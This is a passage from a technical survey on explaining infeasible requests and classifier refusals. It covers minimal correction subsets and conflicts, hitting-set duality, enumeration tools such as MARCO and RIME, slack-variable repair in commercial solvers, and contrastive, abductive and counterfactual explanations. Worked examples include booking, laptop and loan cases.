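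When the constraints are logical clauses, this problem is maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT). A MaxSAT solver satisfies all the fixed clauses and as many of the changeable ones as possible. *Exact and approximate determination of the Pareto set using minimal correction subsets* (2022) explains that the clauses an optimal solution leaves unsatisfied are a smallest correction. Proving that nothing smaller exists can take much more work than finding one minimal correction, so Grégoire and colleagues suggest algorithms like theirs as an approximation when the MaxSAT problem is too hard to solve.

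Even so, a smallest correction can be easier to find than a full list of conflicts. Senthooran and colleagues compared the two on a program that arranges the equipment of an industrial plant. They created 30 impossible layouts by adding contradictory demands. The eight "large" ones have 78 pieces of equipment and 66 pipes. They found the smallest corrections with integer programming, and searched for conflicts for up to four hours with FindMUS, a tool for the modelling language MiniZinc.

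| Task | Time for the eight large layouts |
|---|---|
| One conflict | about a minute or less for seven, 40 minutes for one |
| Smallest correction | 31 seconds to 9 minutes for seven, 70 minutes for one |
| All conflicts | 2 to 7 minutes for three, time limit reached for five |

One of the eight problems contained four separate contradictions. After four hours, FindMUS had reported two conflicts, and relaxing one constraint from each would still have left the plant impossible. The solver found the smallest correction, a set of four constraints, in 96 seconds. The problems are realistic in size, but their contradictions are not a sample of real users' errors, so the times are weak evidence of how often an ordinary refusal will be this hard.

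### Extracting a conflict

Conflicts are still useful for finding corrections, because of the duality. The oldest method for extracting a conflict is the *deletion filter*, which Chinneck and Dravnieks used for linear programs. It starts with all the constraints and removes each in turn, putting a constraint back only if the rest become feasible without it, which shows that the constraint is essential to the conflict.

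If the filter tries BOOKING's constraints in alphabetical order, removing (a) leaves a feasible set, so the filter restores (a). Removing (b), (c) and (d) in turn leaves an infeasible set each time, so they stay out. Removing (e) would then leave only (a), which is feasible, so the filter restores (e), and the conflict is {a, e}. If the filter tries (e) first, it removes (e) permanently and ends with {a, b, c}. Either order takes five solver calls, one per constraint.

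Lera-Leri and colleagues also list an additive method, which starts with no constraints and adds them until the set becomes infeasible, and methods that combine addition with deletion. The deletion filter is still used because it is simple. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) applies it to faulty constraint programs written by a language model.

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, is faster when a small conflict is hidden among many constraints. It splits the constraints in two and tests whole groups. For BOOKING:

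1. Split the demands into {a, b} and {c, d, e}. {a, b} is feasible, so the conflict needs something from the second group.
2. Add (c). {a, b, c} is infeasible, so (d) and (e) are unnecessary, and the algorithm discards both without testing them separately.
3. Since {a, b} was feasible, (c) is essential. By itself, (c) is feasible, so the conflict also needs something from {a, b}.
4. {a, c} is feasible, so (b) is essential.
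5. {b, c} is feasible, so (a) is essential.

The result is {a, b, c}. QuickXplain also makes five calls here, but Junker's bound on its calls is about 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k for a conflict with k members among n constraints. For a conflict with 4 members among 1,000 constraints, QuickXplain takes at most about 72 calls, while the deletion filter takes 1,000.

### From a few conflicts to a smallest correction

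A small change corrects the method of repairing one conflict at a time. Each time the solver returns a new conflict, we discard the old repair and compute a smallest set of constraints that includes at least one from every conflict found so far.

For BOOKING, suppose the first conflict is {a, b, c}. A smallest hitting set has one member, say (b). Without (b), the request is still infeasible, and the solver returns a second conflict, {a, e}. The only smallest set that hits both conflicts is {a}. Without (a), the request is feasible, so the algorithm stops. Every correction must hit both conflicts, and no set smaller than {a} does, so {a} is a smallest correction even if there are other conflicts.

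Welt, Lodemann and colleagues applied this method to automated planning in *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems* (2025). In automated planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. When no sequence reaches the goal, they look for the smallest set of state variables whose removal makes the problem solvable. Removing a variable deletes it from the starting state and from the conditions and effects of every action.

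The example has five variables: x, y, z, p and q. At the start, x is 1 and the rest are 0, and the goal is for p and q to be 1. The first action requires x and y to be 1, and sets z and p to 1. The second requires z to be 1, and sets p to 0 and q to 1. Neither action is ever possible, because nothing can set y to 1 and only the first action can set z to 1. If y is removed, the plan is the first action, then the second, then the first again to restore p.

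Variables in the goal are off limits, because deleting the goal would make any problem solvable. The algorithm therefore starts by removing everything except the goal variables. If the problem is still unsolvable, no correction exists. Otherwise the search proceeds as follows:

1. With nothing removed, the problem is unsolvable. It stays unsolvable without x, but becomes solvable without x and y. So every correction must include y or z, the variables other than x that are outside the goal.
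2. A smallest set that hits {y, z} is {z}. Without z the problem is unsolvable, and it stays so without x and z. Every correction must therefore include y.
3. The smallest set that hits both {y, z} and {y} is {y}. Without y the problem is solvable.

Step 1 stops adding variables to the removed set as soon as one makes the problem solvable. If it had also tried z, it would have found the stronger requirement {y} immediately and saved a round. Welt and colleagues say this step has the most room for improvement.

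They proved that deciding whether a correction of a given size exists is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as deciding whether a plan exists. In the worst case, their hitting-set method still has to run the planner a number of times that is exponential in the number of variables. They compared it with trying all sets in order of size, using modified problems from a 2016 competition on detecting unsolvable problems, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per problem. The text mentions 475 problems, but the nine domains in the results table add up to 388. Of those 388, the hitting-set method solved 329 and trying all sets solved 50.

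The gap grows with the size of the correction. Trying all sets stopped producing results at about 12 variables, while the hitting-set method still found corrections with more than 20. For very small corrections, trying all sets was sometimes faster. The average times are harder to compare because each covers only the problems that method solved. In one domain, trying all sets solved one problem in 376 seconds, while the hitting-set method solved 16 in an average of 641 seconds each.

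The bigger limitation for explaining a refusal is that removing a variable may not be a change the person refused could make. If the variable records whether a truck has fuel, removing it gives a world in which trucks never need any. That may show a modeller where to look for an error, but a person waiting for a delivery couldn't make it happen. Welt and colleagues note that their test problems do not necessarily resemble human modelling errors, and that they know of no collection of problems that does. They also suggest weighting the variables so that the search could prefer more acceptable changes.

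### Listing all the corrections

Someone who dislikes the first correction will want to see others. The solver usually reports each correction it finds, then adds a fixed constraint that requires at least one of that correction's members to hold. After reporting {a}, it must satisfy (a), and it then finds {b, e} and {c, e} in either order. Once it has ruled out all three, no solution is left and the list is complete. If each round uses the optimization above, the corrections appear in order of size or weight.

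There may, however, be far too many minimal corrections. A timetable with 20 separate double bookings has 20 minimal conflicts, but each double booking can be resolved in two ways, so there are 2²⁰ minimal corrections, more than a million. *Premise Set Caching for Enumerating Minimal Correction Subsets*, by Previti, Mencía and colleagues, gives a less extreme example, a formula of eight clauses with three minimal conflicts and 12 minimal corrections. The only general limit comes from a theorem Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928. Because no minimal correction contains another, n constraints can have at most as many minimal corrections as there are ways to choose half of them, which is about 138 billion for 40 constraints. The same limit applies to minimal conflicts.

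Kabir and Meel (2025) distinguish two main ways to list conflicts. The first computes corrections and derives the conflicts from them by the duality. Liffiton and Sakallah, in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, developed an algorithm that finds all minimal conflicts using the relation between satisfiable and unsatisfiable subsets. The second picks a subset whose feasibility is not yet known and, if it is infeasible, shrinks it to a minimal conflict. MARCO, a well-known algorithm of this type, also grows the subset to a maximal satisfiable one if it is feasible, so it finds conflicts and corrections together.

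MARCO keeps a map of the subsets it has not yet classified. A feasible set rules out all its subsets, which must also be feasible, and a conflict rules out everything that contains it. The five demands in BOOKING have 32 subsets, and five results are enough to classify them all:

| Result | Newly classified subsets | Left |
|---|---|---|
| {b, c, d, e} is feasible: correction {a} | 16 | 16 |
| {a, e} is a conflict | 8 | 8 |
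| {a, b, c} is a conflict | 2 | 6 |
| {a, b, d} is feasible: correction {c, e} | 4 | 2 |
| {a, c, d} is feasible: correction {b, e} | 2 | 0 |

The map is a logical formula with one yes/no variable per constraint, and a second solver picks the next subset from it. This avoids storing the subsets one by one.

In *Rotation Based MSS/MCS Enumeration*, Bendík and Černá (2020) compared MARCO with their own program RIME and two others. RIME uses the maximal satisfiable subsets it has already found to deduce that certain other subsets are feasible, which saves solver calls. They tested the programs on 383 formulas from a solver competition, with one hour for each. RIME found the most corrections, or tied for the most, on 227 formulas.

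| Program | Median time to find 10,000 corrections | Solver calls per correction |
|---|---|---|
| RIME | 101 seconds | 1.18 |
| MCSLS | 290 seconds | 5.8 |
| FLINT | 434 seconds | not measured |
| MARCO | 1,062 seconds | 10.15 |

These medians come from the 116 formulas for which every program found at least 10,000 corrections. No program was best on every formula, and FLINT found more corrections than RIME on 121 formulas. All four programs finished the complete list for only 31 of the 383 formulas, and for six formulas none of them found any corrections. A complete list is therefore often infeasible, at least for formulas of this kind, some of which have millions of clauses.

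Previti and colleagues reduced the number of solver calls by storing facts for reuse. For example, demand (a) and the hourly price together imply a cost of at least 60 euros. Once the program has stored this, it can reject (e) in any later set that contains (a) without calling the solver again. In a test on 811 formulas, with half an hour for each, storing such facts helped in essentially every case. On most of the formulas, the program found several orders of magnitude more corrections than CLD, which did better only where both found few.

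In *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration*, Ijima and Yawata (2026) trained a neural network to propose which constraints to delete or add next, based on the conflicts and corrections found so far. The network can be wrong, so a solver always checks the result. If a proposed conflict is actually feasible, the program restores the deleted constraints in reverse order until the set is infeasible again, then shrinks it in the ordinary way. A bad proposal adds solver calls but cannot produce a false conflict.

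Ijima and Yawata report that their method finds more conflicts than conventional methods with the same number of solver calls. That count leaves out the time the network takes, so the method is most promising when each call is slow, as with large simulations. Unlike earlier networks for this task, theirs does not take as input which variables occur in which constraints, and it should work with any solver that can report whether a set of constraints is feasible.

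### Choosing among corrections

The smallest correction is a natural first suggestion, but its size depends on how the modeller divided the requirements into constraints. A wish for a free week counts as one constraint if the modeller wrote it as one, and as five if they wrote one for each working day. Weights can compensate for this, but someone has to choose them. For BOOKING, {a} is the smallest correction and quite possibly the worst, because a computation that needs six hours is useless if it stops after five hours.

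When Senthooran and colleagues showed users of the plant program all the conflicts they could find, there were hundreds, and users were overwhelmed. Methods that reported only the smallest change gave users too little choice. The researchers therefore built a display that connects each constraint to the conflicts it belongs to. When a user selects a constraint, the display highlights the conflicts that changing it would resolve, and the user continues until every conflict is highlighted. Users can also exclude types of constraint they do not want to change, and the display warns them if changing the remaining ones cannot resolve every conflict.

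This lets people build a hitting set by hand without knowing the term. But it depends on a complete list of conflicts, and the search had found only two of the four contradictions in the large layout after four hours. If the list may be incomplete, the program needs to solve the problem again without the selected constraints before anyone relies on the selection.

For a short list, asking about one demand at a time may be easier. Suppose the BOOKING group replies that the run must last six hours. Demand (a) then becomes a fixed constraint, and the remaining minimal corrections are {b, e} and {c, e}. Both include (e), so the group will have to pay more than 50 euros and can choose only whether to start before 9:00 or finish after 14:00.

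## From dropping a constraint to changing it by a stated amount

A minimal correction tells the BOOKING group which demands to give up, but "give up your budget limit" is a poor answer. The group may be unwilling to pay an unlimited sum and quite happy to pay 60 euros. Its three minimal corrections become more useful once they include amounts:

- Run for 5 hours instead of 6.
- Start at 8:00 instead of 9:00, and pay 60 euros instead of 50.
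- Finish at 15:00 instead of 14:00, and pay 60 euros instead of 50.

There are two main ways to compute such amounts. An algorithm can search a set of weaker versions of each constraint, or the solver can measure how far a solution violates each constraint and minimize the total.

### Searching weaker versions

In *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan (2022) give each changeable constraint a *multi-point relaxation space*, a set of versions ordered from strict to weak. The weakest version allows everything, which amounts to dropping the constraint. The order can be partial. For example, "x = 5" can become "x ≤ 5" or "x ≥ 5", and neither is weaker than the other. Whoever builds the model has to define the versions.

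The CounterfactualXplain algorithm starts with every changeable constraint at its weakest. It then takes the constraints in order and tightens each one step by step, calling the solver after every step. If a step makes the problem infeasible, it goes back to the last version that worked and moves to the next constraint. Otherwise, it keeps tightening until it reaches the original demand, then moves on.

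In their example, a shopper wants a Lenovo laptop with a screen of at least 15 inches, at least 512 MB of memory and at least 10 hours of battery life. The recommended laptop costs $2,616.99, so she asks for one that costs at most $2,000. The price limit becomes a fixed constraint, and three laptops in the catalogue satisfy it:

| Brand | Screen | Memory | Battery | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 15.4 inches | 1,024 MB | 2.2 hours | $1,499.99 |
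| Lenovo | 14.0 inches | 512 MB | 4.5 hours | $1,899 |
| HP | 15.0 inches | 512 MB | 4.5 hours | $785.99 |

The first five solver calls restore her demands for brand, screen and memory in full. The sixth shows that 2.2 hours of battery life is possible, and the seventh shows that 4.5 hours is not. The explanation is that she can have a laptop if she lowers her demand for battery life from 10 hours to 2.2.

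Gupta and colleagues concede that the 14-inch Lenovo is arguably closer to the laptop she first saw. Which laptop the algorithm finds depends on the order of the constraints. If battery life came straight after brand, the algorithm would settle on 4.5 hours and could then restore the screen only to 14 inches. If brand came last, it would find the HP. All three answers are minimal because no part of them can be tightened further, but many shoppers would prefer the Lenovo or the HP to a laptop that lasts 2.2 hours.

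In *Counterfactual explanation through constraint relaxation*, Gupta, O'Sullivan and Quesada (2025) revised the algorithm. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of weaker versions of the constraints in a minimal correction, such that these versions and all the other constraints are feasible together. The new algorithm works as follows:

1. Find a minimal correction by adding the demands one at a time. Every demand outside it stays exactly as it was.
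2. Set each demand in the correction to its weakest version.
3. Pick any of these demands, tighten it by one step and call the solver. Repeat while the problem remains feasible.
4. If a step makes the problem infeasible, undo it, rule out that version and all tighter ones, and return to step 3.
5. Stop when no demand can be tightened.

Suppose step 1 gives {b, e} for BOOKING. The algorithm can then lower the cost limit from 100 euros, the price of a whole day, to 60 euros but not to 50. It can also require a start at 8:00 or later, but not at 9:00 or later. This produces the second answer in the list above. Because the choice in step 3 is free, no demand in the correction has priority over the others. The number of solver calls grows at most in proportion to the total number of versions.

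The laptop example shows a drawback of choosing the correction first. No laptop under $2,000 lasts 10 hours, and dropping the battery-life demand is enough to restore feasibility, so that demand alone is the only minimal correction. The new algorithm would therefore always keep the brand and the 15-inch screen and return "2.2 hours". It could never return the other two laptops, which require a second concession but a smaller loss of battery life.

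### A test on project schedules

Gupta and colleagues tested the new algorithm on 465 scheduling problems in which tasks share limited resources and must all finish by a deadline. Each demand concerns a pair of tasks and comes from Allen's interval algebra, which distinguishes 13 relations between two intervals, such as one ending before the other starts. Joining some of these relations with "or" gives weaker demands.

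In one example with 16 demands, the correction contained 11 of them. The algorithm dropped six of these and weakened the other five. For instance, tasks 3 and 7 had to start and end together, but in the weaker version task 3 may end first.

The results differed sharply between two groups of problems. In the first, every demand required one task to end before another started, and the algorithm rarely used a weaker version. This is probably because the only intermediate version lets the second task start the moment the first ends, which saves very little time. In the second group, the researchers replaced these demands with randomly chosen relations, and in every problem the algorithm weakened at least one demand instead of dropping it. However, random relations are a poor guide to what planners ask for, and there has been no user study.

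The plotted results go up to about 70 solver calls and 350 seconds per problem. Most of the time was spent on the scheduling problems themselves, which can be hard to solve even once.

### Measuring violations with slack variables

The other approach adds a *slack variable* to each changeable constraint to measure how far a solution violates it. Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, calls the resulting constraints elastic. For BOOKING, s is again the starting hour, h the number of hours and m the memory in GB. The slack variables v_a to v_e cannot be negative:

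- h + v_a ≥ 6
- s + v_b ≥ 9
- s + h − v_c ≤ 14
- m + v_d ≥ 40
- 10h − v_e ≤ 50

The fixed constraints, such as the opening hours, have no slack variables. The solver then minimizes the weighted sum w_a v_a + w_b v_b + w_c v_c + w_d v_d + w_e v_e. An equality constraint needs two slack variables, one for each direction.

The weights express how bad each kind of change is for the person. Suppose each lost hour of running time counts as 5 for the group, while an hour's shift in the start or finish counts as 1, as do ten extra euros. Then w_a is 5, w_b and w_c are 1, and w_e is 0.1, because v_e is in euros.

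| Change | Violations | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run for 5 hours | v_a = 1 | 5 |
| Start at 8:00 and pay 60 euros | v_b = 1, v_e = 10 | 2 |
| Finish at 15:00 and pay 60 euros | v_c = 1, v_e = 10 | 2 |

Both two-part changes are better for this group than the one-part change, even though the one-part change is the smallest correction. The shorter run would be best only if a lost hour were weighted at less than 2.

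Commercial solvers have functions that add the slack variables automatically, such as those documented in Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis*, IBM's *CPXXfeasopt and CPXfeasopt* and FICO's *problem.repairWeightedInfeasBounds*. Gurobi uses penalties, so a higher number discourages relaxing a constraint. IBM and FICO use preferences and divide by them, so a higher number encourages it. The weight of 0.1 on the budget would be a penalty of 0.1 in Gurobi but a preference of 10 in the other two. A negative preference forbids relaxation in IBM's function, but in FICO's it makes the penalty grow with the square of the violation.

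All three functions can also run a second phase, which optimizes the original objective while keeping the total violation at or close to its minimum. In Gurobi's example, the objective is to minimize x + y, where x and y must be equal, x must lie between 1 and 2, and y must be at least 3. The smallest possible total violation is 1, which the solver can reach by raising the upper limit on x to 3, lowering the limit on y to 2, or letting x and y differ by 1. The second phase lowers the limit on y, because x = y = 2 gives the lowest sum.

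The original objective thus breaks the tie. When an organisation has refused a person's request, that objective is usually the organisation's, and the person might prefer another of the tied changes.

### Counting changes or adding up their sizes

The solver can minimize the number of relaxed constraints, the sum of the violations or the sum of their squares. In IBM's example, the solver relaxes a constraint with preference p by 2 units. The penalty is 1/p when counting relaxed constraints, 2/p when adding violations and 4/p when adding their squares. Counting needs yes/no variables, as in the search for a smallest correction, and these can make the problem much slower to solve.

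Minimizing the total violation often changes far more constraints than necessary. Chinneck lists 14 infeasible linear programs for which the minimum number of constraints that must be relaxed is known. The solution with the least total violation relaxed only that number in four of them. In the worst case, it relaxed 212 constraints when relaxing one would have been enough, and a list of 212 changes is of little use as an explanation, even if each change is small.

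*Example-Driven Intent Synthesis for Constrained Data Bundle Retrieval* (2026) reports a milder version of the same effect in a system that selects text under limits for each topic. When the limits were only slightly too tight, widening only the violated ones changed fewer constraints than IBM's function and gave results of similar quality. IBM's function did slightly better when the limits were much too tight, but the real data had no such cases.

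Squaring the changes favours many small ones over one large one. If the machine could be booked on the half hour, the group could start at 8:30 and finish at 14:30. Shifting two demands by half an hour each adds up to the same total as shifting one by an hour, but the sum of squares is 0.5 instead of 1. The solver would then change three demands, including the budget, when changing two would be enough.

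Counting has the opposite fault, because it ignores size. It would prefer the laptop that lasts 2.2 hours, since that requires only one change.

Senthooran and colleagues therefore combined the two measures in their work on industrial plants. Their solver first minimizes the number of relaxed constraints, then minimizes the total violation among corrections that relax that many. They compared this with an objective that first minimizes the largest single violation and then the total. They also tested both objectives on a second system, which plans how to store and move a city's water.

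| Problem | Fewest constraints first | Smallest maximum first |
|---|---|---|
| Medium plant, four contradictions | 4 constraints, total 5,506 | 7 constraints, total 5,000 |
| Large plant, four contradictions | 4 constraints, total 2,000 | 14 constraints, total 3,348 |
| One-year water plan, pipeline limits | 1 constraint, total 5,267 | 2 constraints, total 3,317 |
| One-year water plan, three contradictions | 3 constraints, total 24,743 | 5 constraints, total 22,533 |

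In the third row, an operator can change one limit by a lot or two limits by less. The better choice depends on the pipelines, which neither objective takes into account.

### Units and weights

Adding up violations makes sense only if their units are comparable. In the plant program, every slack variable is a length, so Senthooran and colleagues could add them without weights. BOOKING mixes hours, gigabytes and euros. If every weight is 1, the shorter run has a total violation of 1 and each of the other changes has a total of 11, because ten euros count as ten units. If the model stored the length of the run in minutes but clock times in hours, the shorter run's total would be 60, and the recommendation would switch to one of the other changes even though the group's wishes were the same.

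Expressing the changes as percentages doesn't solve the problem. An hour is 17% of the requested run, and ten euros are 20% of the budget. But moving the start from 9:00 to 8:00 is a change of 11%, while moving the finish from 14:00 to 15:00 is a change of 7%, although both are moves of one hour. The second percentage is smaller only because 14 is larger than 9.

Counting changes avoids the problem of differing units but does not make the changes comparable. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how language models handle people's preferences, defines the smallest repair as the one with the fewest edits. It notes that this does not define a common distance across rent, time, permissions and required assignments. Grouping constraints can at least reduce how much the count depends on the way the modeller split up the demands. IBM's *IloCplex Relaxation* describes a function in which relaxing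 a whole group can count as one change.

In *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation*, Özer and Wolfert (2026) object that analysts often choose the penalty weights themselves instead of asking the people affected. They argue that a departure from a limit should be judged by how people value it rather than by its physical size. For each negotiable limit, they propose a function that converts the result into a preference score from 0 to 100. The solver then maximizes the combined score, while limits such as those on safety stay fixed.

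Such a function can express things that a constant weight cannot, such as that losing one hour is as bad as losing two because a shorter run is useless. But someone has to supply these functions. In one version of the method, each negotiable limit needs two functions and two weights, so the BOOKING group would have to provide ten functions and ten weights. That may be reasonable for the marine contractor in the paper's example, but it is a lot to ask of someone booking a machine.

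A system can also infer the weights from what a person has already said. In *AWARE-US*, Kurmaz (2026) tested this on 122 requests that no car in a catalogue met. Each request came with a short description of an imaginary buyer, written to reflect known weights, and a language model had to work out from a conversation which demand mattered least. The best method relaxed the right demand 56% of the time. Two thirds of the requests had four demands to choose from, so this is better than guessing but too unreliable to use without asking the buyer. The models had only 8 or 9 billion parameters, and current ones would probably do better.

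### Changes the person cannot make

The simplest way to rule out an impossible change to a constraint is to give that constraint no slack. If the group's data don't arrive until 9:00, demand (b) is fixed, and the best answer under the weights above is to finish at 15:00 and pay 60 euros.

Often a person can make a change, but only by a limited amount. FICO's function accepts an upper limit on each violation. If the group can raise at most 5 more euros, we add v_e ≤ 5. Six hours are then no longer possible, and the only remaining answer is to run for 5 hours. The function treats a limit of zero as no limit, so to forbid a change, the modeller has to set that change's preference to zero instead.

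If the group has only 55 euros and needs all six hours, even the relaxed problem is infeasible, so the correct answer is that no change the group can make would be enough. In such cases, FICO's function can return a minimal conflict, which here would show that six hours at the hourly price cost more than 55 euros.

### Offering alternatives

When nobody knows the weights, the program can offer several changes and let the person choose. It should leave out any change that is at least as large as another in every respect and larger in at least one. After each answer, the program adds a fixed constraint that at least one part of the next answer must be smaller than the same part of this one. If the first answer is to start at 8:00 and pay 60 euros, the next must have v_b < 1 or v_e < 10. For BOOKING, this produces the three answers at the start of the section and then stops, because no others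 remain. For the laptops, it would produce all three models in the table.

Solving repeatedly with different weights also gives alternatives, but it can miss good compromises. Suppose a person could shift one demand by 3, shift another by 3, or shift both by 2. No positive weights give the last option the smallest weighted total, yet some people would choose it.

Senthooran and colleagues let users choose which constraints to relax before the solver computes any amounts. The user selects a correction on the display of conflicts, and the program adds slack variables only to the constraints in that correction. The solver returns the smallest total change, which the user can adopt or adjust before solving again. For a constraint with alternatives, such as "A is left of B or above it", the solver picks one alternative and measures how far the solution is from satisfying it.

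How much choice to offer users depends partly on how long the solver takes. The researchers tested 14 infeasible plans, each covering one year or five, for a water system with 11 reservoirs and 46 connections. Every method finished within about two minutes, including those that list all the conflicts. For this system, they recommend showing users the full list, because an operator can often resolve a conflict in several ways. For the plant program, where a full list can take hours, they suggest that experienced users start with the quick answer from the slack variables. Users who are less experienced or have more time would benefit from seeing the conflicts as well.

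These recommendations are based on the measured times and the researchers' own experience of using the programs. The researchers developed the system with industry users, who were sceptical or confused at first but later wanted to see its solutions. They did not test whether the displays help people choose better changes, which they say still requires an evaluation with users.

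## Finding which inputs to change in a classifier's decision

Many refusals come from a *classifier*, a program that assigns each case to a class such as "approve" or "refuse". People write some classifiers as explicit rules, but algorithms learn many others from past cases. Someone whom a classifier turns down has usually made no list of demands to relax, but the data about that person can take the place of the demands.

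### Inputs as changeable constraints

To explain why a lender's classifier refused an applicant, the solver needs:

- fixed constraints that describe how the classifier reaches its decision,
- a fixed constraint that the decision is "approve",
- a changeable constraint for each input, such as income, that sets it to the applicant's actual value.

These constraints cannot all be satisfied, because the classifier refuses anyone with exactly this data. A minimal correction subset is then a minimal set of inputs that could be changed to get approval while the others stay the same. In the literature on classifiers, this is called a *contrastive explanation*. A minimal conflict, called an *abductive explanation*, is a minimal set of inputs whose present values rule out approval, whatever the other inputs are. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) set out this correspondence in *On Relating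 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. The hitting-set duality also carries over, so the explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of those of the other kind.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example of a classifier with three yes/no inputs. It returns class 1 if (x1 and x2) or x3 holds, and class 0 otherwise. Suppose class 1 means that a loan is approved, and the inputs record whether the applicant has a steady job (x1), savings (x2) and a guarantor (x3). An applicant with only a steady job has the inputs (1, 0, 0), so the lender refuses the loan.

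If the solver drops the constraint x2 = 0, it finds (1, 1, 0), and if it drops x3 = 0 instead, it finds (1, 0, 1). The lender approves both. Dropping only x1 = 1 doesn't lead to an approval. The contrastive explanations are therefore {2} and {3}: savings or a guarantor could have changed the decision. The only abductive explanation is {2, 3}, because the lender refuses everyone who has neither, with or without a job.

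As in BOOKING, anything the applicant cannot change, such as place of birth, becomes a fixed constraint. A fixed constraint can also limit the direction of a change, such as preventing age from falling.

With more than two classes, the explanation depends on which decision the fixed constraint requires. Suppose the lender can also refer an application to a clerk. If the constraint requires "approve", the conflicts show why the lender did not approve the loan, but they may leave open whether it would refuse or refer the application. To find inputs that suffice for the refusal, we need a constraint that allows every decision except "refuse". The duality between contrastive and abductive explanations holds only for this second constraint.

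Someone also has to translate the classifier into constraints. In a decision tree, each set of inputs follows a path of tests to a leaf, which gives the class. The constraint model can have a 0/1 variable for each leaf, require exactly one of them to be 1, and let a leaf's variable be 1 only if the inputs meet every condition on the path to it. Tree ensembles, such as those the program XGBoost trains, add up scores from many trees, so a further constraint compares the totals. In a common type of neural network, each ReLU unit computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum or 0, whichever is larger. An exact model needs a 0/1 variable for each unit to record which of the two it outputs.

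In their 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues listed all explanations of both kinds for tree ensembles trained on six datasets, including data on lending and on repeat offending. Depending on the dataset, the average decision had 2 to 67 contrastive explanations, with an average of 1.4 to 3.6 inputs in each. Listing both kinds took 0.1 to 17 seconds per decision.

They also trained an ensemble to distinguish real images of handwritten digits from artificial ones. Many of the small contrastive explanations consisted of pixels at the edge of the image. The program that made the artificial images tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the classifier relied on this defect. Contrastive explanations can thus help a classifier's developers as well as the people it turns down.

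### Which new values?

A contrastive explanation lists the inputs to change but not their new values. If it lists only income, at least one other income would lead to approval, but not every other income would. With yes/no inputs, the new values are known because each input has only one other value and every input in a minimal set has to change.

Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022), in *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration*, studied neural networks that classify black-and-white images of digits, with pixels as the inputs. They trained a small ensemble of trees to imitate each network on images similar to the one in question, rather than encoding the network itself, and then listed the ensemble's minimal corrections. The average number of corrections per image ranged from about 4,800 to 99,000, depending on the digit, and one image had more than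 640,000. They note that no user could process such a list. Each correction also needs checking against the network itself, because it was computed for the ensemble, which was 93% to 99% accurate on average.

*Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) sets the new values for medical data in advance. Any measurement outside its normal range can move only to the nearest end of that range, so a body mass index of 40 becomes 24.9. Similar patients therefore get the same targets, which makes the advice more consistent. The program then only has to find the minimal sets of measurements to change, which it does by ruling out subsets and supersets as MARCO does.

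That search assumes that moving one more measurement into its normal range never makes the desired prediction less likely. The corresponding assumption always holds when a program only drops constraints, but the structure of a neural network doesn't ensure that setting an input to a particular new value can only help. The method also requires normal ranges, which many inputs don't have.

Whenever the solver finds that a change is possible, it supplies the new values by returning a *witness*, a complete case with a different decision. The witness for {2} is (1, 1, 0).

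### From a single case to a guarantee

A witness guarantees the changed decision only for its exact input values. If the applicant builds up savings but loses the job in the meantime, the data become (0, 1, 0) and the lender refuses again. A guarantor would secure the loan whatever happened to the job and the savings. Neither the contrastive explanations nor their witnesses show this difference, and the job appears in no explanation of either kind.

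One definition of a more complete answer draws on the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in all the worlds closest to ours in which A is true. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, building on work by the logicians Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini, treat every possible case as a world and measure the distance between two worlds by the number of inputs that differ. A *closest-world counterfactual* lists, joined by "or", all the cases that change the decision with the fewest changed inputs. For the loan, it simplifies to "savings or a guarantor".

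Such a list can be extremely long, or infinite if an input such as income can take any value in a range. It also omits every option that changes more inputs than the minimum. For BOOKING, it would include the shorter run but neither of the two-part changes. For the loan, the applicant still can't learn from the list to keep the job, because the job is unchanged in all the closest cases.

Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*, which has three parts:

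- the inputs to change,
- a witness, which gives their new values,
- the *support*, a set of inputs that must keep their present values.

Every case that has the new values for the first set and the present values for the support must get a different decision, whatever the remaining inputs are. For the loan, there are two such explanations:

| Change | Support | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire savings | Job | Guarantor |
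| Find a guarantor | None | Job, savings |

The minimal sets of inputs to change are the contrastive explanations. Putting all the other inputs into the support turns any contrastive explanation into a conjunctive one, but the result covers only the witness. A conjunctive explanation is more useful when its support is small.

The guarantee applies only to the exact new values in the witness. If the witness raises an income to £45,000, the explanation does not by itself show that £46,000 would also be enough, though it may well be, or that £44,000 would be too little.

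### How to compute the support

The method finds a contrastive explanation for the present case, then an abductive explanation for its witness:

1. Find the inputs to change by testing one input at a time, as in the simplest search for a correction. The last case found with a different decision is the witness.
2. Optionally, look for better new values for these inputs, such as values that put the case further from the boundary between the two decisions.
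3. Apply the deletion filter to the other inputs, freeing each one if the new decision remains certain without it. The inputs that are still held at the end are the support.

Suppose the algorithm takes the loan inputs in the order job, guarantor, savings. The decision can still change when the job is fixed, and when the lack of a guarantor is fixed too, but not when the lack of savings is also fixed, so savings are the input to change. In step 3, freeing the job would allow (0, 1, 0), which the lender refuses, so the job belongs to the support. Freeing the guarantor allows no refused case, so it can be left out of the support. If step 1 takes savings before the guarantor, the algorithm returns the other explanation.

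Step 3 can skip the inputs that change. If the new decision were certain even with one of them free, the applicant could leave that input at its old value, and the set from step 1 would not have been minimal. For n inputs, of which k change, the method makes n solver calls in step 1 and at most n − k in step 3.

### Tests on tree ensembles and neural networks

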